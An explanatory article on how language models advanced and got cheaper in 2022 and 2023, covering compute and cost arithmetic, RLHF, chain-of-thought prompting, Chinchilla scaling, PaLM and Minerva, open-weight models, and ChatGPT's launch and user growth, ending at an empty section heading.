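# The pace of language-model progress in 2022 and 2023: capability gains, cheap chatbots and falling costs

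## What a language model was, and what it cost to make and use, at the start of 2022

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a piece of text is likely to continue. It can also write, by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Large language models can translate, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. At the start of 2022 they were mainly a tool for programmers and researchers. By the end of 2023 they had become a mass product, and small teams had built passable chatbots for a few hundred dollars. The best-known model at the start of 2022 was GPT-3, which the San Francisco company OpenAI had presented in May 2020. It illustrates nearly every term needed to understand the later history.

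### From predicting text to following instructions

Text enters the program as tokens, each of which is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. OpenAI's price list, *Language models*, equates 1,000 tokens with about 750 English words. The ratio varies with the kind of text. The web pages used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token.

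The probability of a whole text is a product of probabilities for single tokens, as Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, set out:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A program that assigns a probability to every possible next token can therefore both score a text and write one. Running a finished model to produce text is called inference.

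A language model turns text into probabilities using its parameters, adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its inputs before adding up the results, many times over. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Training software sets a model's parameters by comparing its probabilities with the token that actually came next in a stretch of real text, then shifting the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, repeated this over 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. They drew more often on the sources they thought better, so the run covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of the filtered web crawl. The resulting parameter values, saved in a file, are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, while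 people without them can use it only on the holder's terms.

A model fresh from this process is called a base model. It continues text, and nothing in its training rewards doing what a user asks. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because the web also contains lists of questions. GPT-3 users worked around this with few-shot prompting, in which they put worked examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and left the last one for the model to complete. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the final word of a passage, Brown and colleagues measured 76% accuracy without examples. With the same parameters, accuracy rose to 86% when they rephrased the task as filling in a blank and included several solved examples.

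Fine-tuning does change the parameters. It is further training of an existing model on a much smaller, chosen dataset, and when that dataset consists of requests paired with good answers, the usual name is instruction tuning. FLAN and T0, two models of 2021, came about this way. OpenAI went a step further with a method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described in detail:

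1. Some 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst. The team trained a separate reward model to predict these rankings.
3. On about 31,000 further prompts, an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its outputs earned higher scores from the reward model.

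The ranking and the adjustment together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. These datasets are tiny compared with 300 billion tokens, yet the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model. They were judging helpfulness, mostly on prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, so their preference does not show that the small model matched the large one in knowledge.

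### Training compute, and how it becomes dollars

The standard measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule for it that needs only two numbers. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more. Hence

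training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

and for GPT-3

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues put the figure at 3.14 × 10²³, using the unrounded parameter count. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost ten years for that. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, which usually adds less than 10% for models like GPT-3. Researchers still use the rule. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it to compare models but notes that actual compute depends on the implementation.

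Inference needs only the first two of the six operations, so *LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, estimates the operations for inference as 2 × parameters × tokens. For GPT-3 this comes to 350 billion operations per token, so training it took as much arithmetic as using it to process 900 billion tokens.

To get from operations to money one needs the price of renting a chip for an hour, usually a graphics processing unit or GPU, and the share of its advertised speed that the run really achieves. That share is always well below 100%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The calculation is

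GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × share used × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour.

Suppose a chip has a peak of 100 trillion operations per second, the training run achieves 30% of that peak, and an hour on the chip costs $2. GPT-3's compute then takes 2.9 million GPU-hours and costs $5.8 million. These inputs are illustrative round numbers, not OpenAI's figures, and the estimate depends heavily on them. If the run achieved only 15% of the peak, it would cost twice as much, and a company that owns its chips pays a different price from one that rents them.

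OpenAI also paid for more than the final training run. It trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the large one, and the compute figures in its paper imply that these added about 14% to the compute used. Salaries, failed attempts and preliminary experiments added further costs. After a bug let some test questions into GPT-3's training data, Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining the model was not feasible because of the cost.

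### The price of use

Customers reached GPT-3 through an API, which let their own software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI charged by the token. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*, the largest version, Davinci, cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens until September 2022, or $60 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists the same price for November 2021. Three smaller versions cost $6, $1.20 and $0.80 per million tokens.

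GPT-3 could handle at most 2,048 tokens at a time, including both the prompt and the answer. A request that used all of them cost about 12 cents, so 100,000 such requests a day would have cost about $12,000. Few-shot prompting was expensive because the customer paid for the worked examples again with every request. A model that followed a plain instruction made most of those tokens unnecessary.

### What MMLU and MATH test

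Two tests come up often in the record of these years. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that students collected in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine and law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100 (the answer is 76). A law question asks whether a salesman who ignored a "no salesmen" sign and was injured by a buried explosive charge can recover damages from the owner. The prompt includes up to five solved questions, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable.

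GPT-3 scored 43.9%. It did best on US foreign policy, with 69%, and was close to chance on college chemistry, with 26%. The three cheaper versions scored about 25% overall, no better than chance. By December 2021 the record was 60.0%, which Rae and colleagues reported for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's sister company DeepMind. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The test's makers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam results where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

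MATH is harder and leaves no room for lucky guesses among four options. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and a model has to produce the exact final answer. In one of the easier problems Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver has to count the different pairs he can choose. (There are seven: one yellow pair and six of mixed colours.)

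The best score at the end of 2021 was 6.9%, achieved by GPT-2, an older model, after extra training on millions of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, without that training, scored 5.2%. For comparison, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to a handful of university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. So few people and problems allow only a rough comparison, but both students scored far above the models. Larger size alone seemed unlikely to close the gap. Extending the trend they saw, the researchers calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would have to come from new methods.

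### Who could use such a model, and who could build one

OpenAI kept control of GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model through an API, which it opened in June 2020 as a private beta for selected applicants. OpenAI (2020) said it chose this over publishing the model because the income would pay for research, the largest models were too expensive for most organisations to run, and it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not recall a published model. Microsoft got more than the other customers, because OpenAI agreed in September 2020 to license GPT-3 to it for its own products and services (OpenAI, 2020).

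Even so, use grew quickly among developers. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications by March 2021, tens of thousands of developers, and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day, or about 6 billion tokens. If the largest model had generated all of them, five months of output would have taken as much computation as the training run. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately. They could also type prompts into a web page called the Playground. OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live, and it banned adult content, political campaigning and several other uses. People who were not developers usually used GPT-3 through products that others had built with it.

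Very few organisations could build a rival to GPT-3. Besides DeepMind with Gopher, the companies that had trained or announced models of at least GPT-3's size included the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, which sold access to its 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1, and Nvidia and Microsoft, with a joint model of 530 billion parameters. The main obstacle was the cost of chips, followed by a lack of expertise. According to the Gopher paper, the model's parameters and the working data for training filled 2.5 tebibytes of memory, while each processor core had 16 gibibytes. At least 160 cores therefore had to share the model during training, and few engineers knew how to make thousands of processors work together on such a job. The paper has 80 authors. University groups without those resources could not download a finished model of this size either, because the first ones with open weights came out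 later in 2022.

### Three quantities that move separately

Remarks about AI getting cheaper or more expensive can refer to any of three things:

- the cost of training the best model that exists at a given date;
- the cost of training a model of some fixed quality, for instance one that scores 43.9% on MMLU;
- the price of using a model of some fixed quality, per million tokens.

The cost of the best model can rise even as computation gets cheaper, because its makers decide how much to buy. If computation becomes 30% cheaper and the leading company buys three times as much, its bill more than doubles. Cheaper computation may encourage this, since each dollar then buys a better model. Gopher took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to the factor-of-six rule, or 1.6 times as much as GPT-3.

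When quality is held fixed, every saving lowers the cost. Chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better methods reach the same score with fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The effect of better methods was already visible in 2020. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, five points above GPT-3, although its base model had taken only about a tenth of GPT-3's training compute, according to estimates by Brown and colleagues. UnifiedQA was specialized for answering questions and could not replace GPT-3 for general text generation, so "fixed quality" always means quality on a particular test.

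The price of using a language model can fall without anyone training a new one. OpenAI's price cut of September 2022 applied to its existing GPT-3 models, which its engineers had learned to run more efficiently. Larger savings come from smaller models, because the computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters. With the same training compute as GPT-3, a developer could train a model with 17.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and it would need a tenth of the computation per token in use. At the start of 2022 hardly anyone built models that way. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any additional compute should go into a larger model and little into more text, and GPT-3 and Gopher, despite their different sizes, had both trained on 300 billion tokens.

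## Capability gains in 2022 before ChatGPT

The first advance of 2022 was a change to the prompt and required no training. Few-shot prompts normally paired each example question with its answer. In January, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google added the working between the two, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Instead of going straight to the answer, 11, the prompt now stated that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given a new problem, the model followed the pattern and wrote out its own steps before answering. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with the ordinary prompt and 9, the correct answer, with the worked example.

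The main test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Eight handwritten examples of step-by-step solutions more than doubled the share of problems solved by the largest GPT-3 model and by PaLM, a Google model released in April and added in a later revision of the paper. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, the technique made little difference or slightly hurt performance.

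One possible explanation for why chain-of-thought prompting worked was that longer answers give a model more computation to use on a problem, since it does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token. Wei and colleagues tested this by prompting models to write a row of dots in place of the reasoning steps. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps, as it was when the reasoning came after the answer. Both the content of the steps and their position before the answer therefore mattered. The team also read 50 solutions in which a 137-billion-parameter model had reached the right result, and found the reasoning sound throughout in 48 of them. Researchers later found an even simpler method. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to trigger a chain of thought.

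OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which Ouyang's team described in March, instead improved answers by changing the parameters, using the human-feedback procedure set out above. The contractors still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples. On tasks where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

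The prompts were mostly in English and the judges had also produced the training data, though contractors who had no part in that work preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT's training also lowered its scores below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some of the original next-token training. A model could become more useful to customers while scoring lower on public tests because the tests did not resemble customers' requests. FLAN and T0, the instruction-tuned models of 2021, were trained on public test collections that were mostly classification and question answering. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write text, with 46% of their prompts requesting some kind of generation and another 11% brainstorming. On such prompts, the contractors clearly preferred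 InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that the team had tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

### Chinchilla: smaller models, more text

At the start of 2022, most of the largest models had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, in line with the advice of Kaplan's team to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. In March, DeepMind researchers overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens to find which combination of model size and training data gave the best result for a given amount of compute.

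They judged models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 2.0 means that the typical probability was e⁻², or about 13.5%.

The team estimated the best balance in three ways. It followed models of fixed size through runs of different lengths. It fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each, which produced a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally it fitted a formula to all the results:

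L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third the penalty for limited training text. With the published constants the formula reads

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

All three methods led to nearly the same advice, to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should grow a little more than threefold. Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. The learning rate should shrink on a schedule that matches the length of the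 run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every model and taken results for shorter runs from partway through longer ones, when the adjustments were still too large. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the trend.

The formula shows that Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, was trained on too little data for its size. Its size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, so making the model larger could lower its loss by at most 0.05. DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher.

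Chinchilla's test results supported the scaling law. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers, it averaged 65.1%, against Gopher's 54.4%. Running Chinchilla also took only a quarter of the computation per token. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text. It was also the only test of the law at that scale.

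### A worked example, and the dispute over the constants

The same formula shows how much compute GPT-3's makers could have saved. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens it gives

1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002.

For a model of 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens it gives

1.69 + 0.111 + 0.206 = 2.007.

The two losses are almost equal, but the smaller model takes 1.10 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 65% less than the larger model's 3.15 × 10²³. The comparison is between two models that DeepMind might have trained on its own data, since loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens.

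Two years later the constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's raw results, so they recovered 240 of them from a published chart, in which the position of each dot gave size and compute and its colour gave the loss. The published formula fitted these points badly. Much of the misfit came from rounding: DeepMind's unrounded value for β was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The rest came from the fitting software, which had stopped before reaching the best values, as one of the lead authors of the Chinchilla paper confirmed. The same fault had produced error margins so narrow that some 600,000 training runs would have been necessary to justify them. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit is

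L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With the corrected constants, the 30-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 trillion tokens to match GPT-3, up from 610 billion, which cuts the saving in training compute to 37%. A model of about 41 billion parameters matches GPT-3 with the least training compute, saving 39%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
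|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.002 | 2.009 |
| 30 billion | 610 billion | 1.10 × 10²³ | 2.007 | 2.029 |
| 30 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.98 × 10²³ | 1.976 | 2.009 |
| 41 billion | 777 billion | 1.91 × 10²³ | 1.983 | 2.009 |

The practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter survived the correction. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at that ratio, in line with its first two methods, while the faulty formula implied about 70. The corrected formula implies about 20, which removes a contradiction from the original paper. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) examined a different weakness, which is that the original paper's parameter counts disagree with its descriptions of the models by up to 15%. The ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. It is much less certain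 far beyond the range of the experiments. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40.

The ratio shows only how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that developers often exceed it by a wide margin on purpose, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. A company that expects heavy use can recover the extra training cost through cheaper inference.

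### PaLM and Minerva

Google announced PaLM on 4 April, and its design still followed the older practice of training a large model on few tokens per parameter. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. Training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the factor-of-six rule, eight times as much as GPT-3. The same compute could have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter.

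Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that PaLM beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. It could also explain a joke that was not on the web. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 58% of the GSM8K math problems. The previous best was 55%, by a version of GPT-3 that was fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and used an external calculator and a second model to check its solutions. Children aged 9 to 12, the intended age group, solve 60% on average. The training run kept 6,144 chips at 57.8% of their peak speed, the highest share yet for a model of this scale.

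PaLM scored only 8.8% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The published record was still 6.9%, set in 2021. On 30 June, another Google team presented Minerva, which reached 50.3% (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*).

The first was further training on technical text. The team collected 38.5 billion tokens of it, a little over half from scientific papers and the rest from web pages with formulas. Ordinary cleaning programs remove or garble mathematical notation, so earlier training data contained little of it intact. The Minerva team's program removed the web formatting and kept the formulas. The team then continued PaLM's training on this text, mixed with 5% general text to preserve the model's other skills. The largest version was trained on 26 billion additional tokens, which used about 3% as much compute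 as PaLM's original training. Given four solved examples and one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%.

The second step was majority voting, which happens entirely at the time of use:

1. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, 64 in this case. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and groups equivalent answers together, so that 1/√3 and √3/3 count as one.
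3. The most common answer wins.

The method works without an answer key because mistakes lead to many different answers, while correct solutions agree. It raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the additional accuracy was expensive. Sixty-four solutions of 512 tokens, the maximum length the team allowed, would have cost about $2 per problem at the price of GPT-3's Davinci, and PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

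The jump from 6.9% somewhat overstates the progress made in six months, because nobody had published a score for a recent general model. OpenAI's davinci-002, which customers could already use, scored 19.1% when the Minerva team tested it. Still, the test's makers had been right that progress would depend more on new methods than on size, since a Minerva model with only 62 billion parameters scored 43.4% with voting.

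To check whether the model had memorised the answers, the team searched the web pages in its training data for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high agreement, and found none of them. The team also reworded 20 solved problems or changed their numbers, and accuracy did not systematically fall. A more serious limitation is that the team scored only final answers. After reading solutions by hand, the researchers estimated that 8% of the correct answers relied on faulty or incomplete reasoning, and 30% at the highest difficulty level. Minerva also had no calculator, and many of the smaller versions' mistakes were arithmetic errors.

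### The best MMLU score through the year

Gopher's 60.0% was the highest MMLU score at the start of 2022. In March, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, already above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected for June 2023. PaLM then scored higher than Chinchilla on at least the science and mathematics subjects, with 58.7% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. On those same subjects, Minerva scored 63.9% when it gave one answer per question and 75.0% when the most common of several answers was used.

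The last gains before ChatGPT came from a small amount of additional training of PaLM. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, October 2022) described training PaLM to fill in passages missing from the middle of a text, using the words on both sides, as well as to continue texts. This training used about 1.3 billion tokens of the same text as before and 0.16% of the original compute, and it took five days on 512 chips. The resulting model, U-PaLM, beat PaLM on 21 of 26 standard language tasks. A half-trained PaLM given the same kind of additional training matched the fully trained model with about half the compute.

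A second Google group fine-tuned PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, some with step-by-step solutions, using another 0.2% of the original compute. Combining the two methods produced Flan-U-PaLM. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022), published on 29 November, reported that it scored 75.4% on MMLU. The record had risen by 15 points in a year and was about 14 points below the estimate for human experts. Part of the last increase came from a more generous test procedure, in which Flan-U-PaLM reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over several answers, whereas Chinchilla had picked a letter directly.

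### Open weights that few could run

In May, researchers outside the large companies gained access to a model of GPT-3's size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, OPT-175B, roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tests with no examples in the prompt. When both models were given examples, OPT-175B's average score across the tests was somewhat lower than GPT-3's.

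Meta also published the logbook of the training run, which shows how difficult such work was even with enough money. The team used 992 Nvidia A100 chips, which at the reported speed could process 300 billion tokens in about 25 days without interruptions. But over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Several times the loss rose sharply, and the engineers had to return to an earlier saved state and continue with smaller adjustments to the model.

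Two more large models followed that year. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, built by several hundred researchers in the BigScience collaboration. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes a model for English and Chinese, built at Tsinghua University in Beijing with support from the company Zhipu AI.

The first obstacle to using any of these models was memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of OPT-175B take up 350 gigabytes. An A100 chip holds at most 80, so a user needed five just to load OPT-175B or BLOOM, and four for GLM-130B. GLM-130B's developers aimed, among other things, to make inference affordable. Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory, but even at four bits per parameter their model took up 65 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card could hold.

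Anyone could download the OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, but Meta gave out the largest, OPT-175B, only on request, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, so a start-up could not build a product on it. OPT-175B was also a base model, without the tuning that had made InstructGPT more helpful than GPT-3, and it was undertrained by Chinchilla's standard, with fewer than two tokens per parameter.

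In mid-November Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model for science with up to 120 billion parameters, trained mainly on papers, reference works and scientific databases. *Galactica* (2022) reports a score of 20.4% on MATH, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, although Minerva had scored 33.6% in June with a single answer per problem. The website invited visitors to have the model write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and answers to scientific questions. Scientists quickly posted examples of confident, well-formatted text that was false, some of it with invented references, and Meta withdrew the demo within days. The paper's abstract, which *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024) reprints, announced an open release of the weights.

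### Why little of this reached the public

The companies that built the strongest models of 2022 kept them internal. Google and DeepMind published papers on Chinchilla, PaLM and Minerva but did not release the weights or let the public query the models. Zhang and colleagues complained in May that full access to large models was limited to "a few highly resourced labs", while everyone else could at best use some of them through a paid API. People outside the field therefore saw the year's progress mostly as scores on unfamiliar tests.

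The publicly available techniques took some knowledge to use. Anyone with an OpenAI account could try chain-of-thought prompting, but they first had to learn that the wording of a prompt could double a model's accuracy. InstructGPT removed much of that difficulty because it followed plain requests. Customers could use it through the API or the Playground, which were both built for developers and charged by the token. Only 8.4% of the customer prompts in the sample that Ouyang and colleagues classified were chat. OpenAI did not offer a model of this kind on a free chat page until the end of November.

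## ChatGPT and GPT-4: November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a website that anyone could use for free after creating an account. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3, and that this model had finished training early that year. Developers could already pay to use a closely related model. Two days before ChatGPT's launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), the company had released text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback.

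### Tuning for conversation

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the InstructGPT procedure, using conversations in place of single requests. Human trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's lines. OpenAI converted its InstructGPT examples to the same format and mixed them in. To collect data for the reward model, trainers chatted with the bot. OpenAI then picked one of the bot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It repeated the cycle of ranking and adjusting the model several times.

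A language model needs little extra software to hold a conversation. Each time the user writes a message, the software includes the earlier turns in the prompt, and the model continues the text. Users can therefore ask for a shorter version or point out a mistake without restating the request, even if they know nothing about writing prompts.

The announcement compared ChatGPT's and InstructGPT's responses to a request with a false premise, which asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him if he had arrived in 2015.

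OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and explained why this was hard to fix. The reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Making the model more cautious caused it to refuse questions it could answer correctly. The trainers' demonstrations could also add to the problem, because the trainers wrote from their own knowledge, while the best answer depends on what the model has learned. A model trained to copy confident answers about facts it hasn't learned may also give confident answers about other facts it hasn't learned.

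OpenAI launched ChatGPT's dialogue tuning and its free web page together, so their effects on its popularity are hard to separate. But text-davinci-003, which went on sale two days earlier, had most of the same ability and attracted little notice outside the field. This suggests that much of ChatGPT's popularity came from being free and available on a web page.

Offering ChatGPT for free was expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per chat. If 13 million people a day had one chat each at two cents, computing would cost $260,000 a day, or about $8 million a month. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes internal documents that projected less than $30 million of revenue for 2022 and $416 million of spending on computing and data.

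### What OpenAI expected

The project nearly ended before the launch. Kahn reports that a team began work on the chatbot in early 2022 because dialogue provides constant human feedback, which suits reinforcement learning. The first testers did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. In Kahn's retelling of an interview with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, releasing the general chatbot was by then "almost" a Hail Mary, and Brockman admitted he had doubted it would work.

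Brockman told Forbes much the same in February 2023: "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). According to Forbes, OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn and reversed course in November, after the specialised bots had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had raised public interest in AI. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, but it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

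OpenAI regarded the release as a "research preview", meant to collect feedback on the model's flaws. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, the OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus says the team did not want to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". Many employees did not notice the launch. Some who did ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee's account in a passage that Willison reprinted from The Atlantic. On 5 December Altman announced that more than a million people had signed up.

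OpenAI's people told these stories after the success, when modest expectations made it look more impressive, and the story of the betting pool comes from one unnamed employee. Some independent evidence supports them, however. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) noted that ChatGPT's servers were still often overloaded in February 2023. OpenAI would presumably have set aside more computers if it had foreseen the demand. The size of the error also fits what Altman told an audience in January, that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention.

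### Counting the users

The best-known figure about ChatGPT, 100 million users after two months, is an estimate by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not a count from OpenAI. It refers to monthly active users in January 2023 and is based on website traffic estimates from the firm Similarweb. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), a Reuters story in Inquirer Business, also gives the analysts' estimate of 13 million visitors on an average January day, more than double the December level. The figures vary even between reports of the same research. ITIF cites a UBS estimate of 57 million users by the end of December, while *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives a figure of 123 million monthly users, taken from the UBS note itself.

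*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) that uses OpenAI's own records, dates 100 million weekly users to November 2023, ten months after the UBS estimate. Altman gave the same weekly figure for 2023 in a speech covered by Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). The two dates are consistent because 100 million weekly users are a larger audience than 100 million monthly users. Someone who opens ChatGPT once in January is a monthly user but adds to the weekly count in only one week. Many people who tried the chatbot in its first winter probably used it only once or twice.

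By July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the number of weekly users at 700 million. OpenAI reached a billion in 2026, later than it had planned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. The latest count, from an OpenAI briefing in the first week of December 2026, is about 1.2 billion weekly users. Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 100 million paid subscriptions, or roughly one for every twelve weekly users.

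| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | Chatterji and colleagues |
| February 2025 | 400 million | The Next Web |
| July 2025 | 700 million | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Tech.eu |
| February 2026 | 900 million | The Next Web |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | Faisal |

### Was it the fastest ever?

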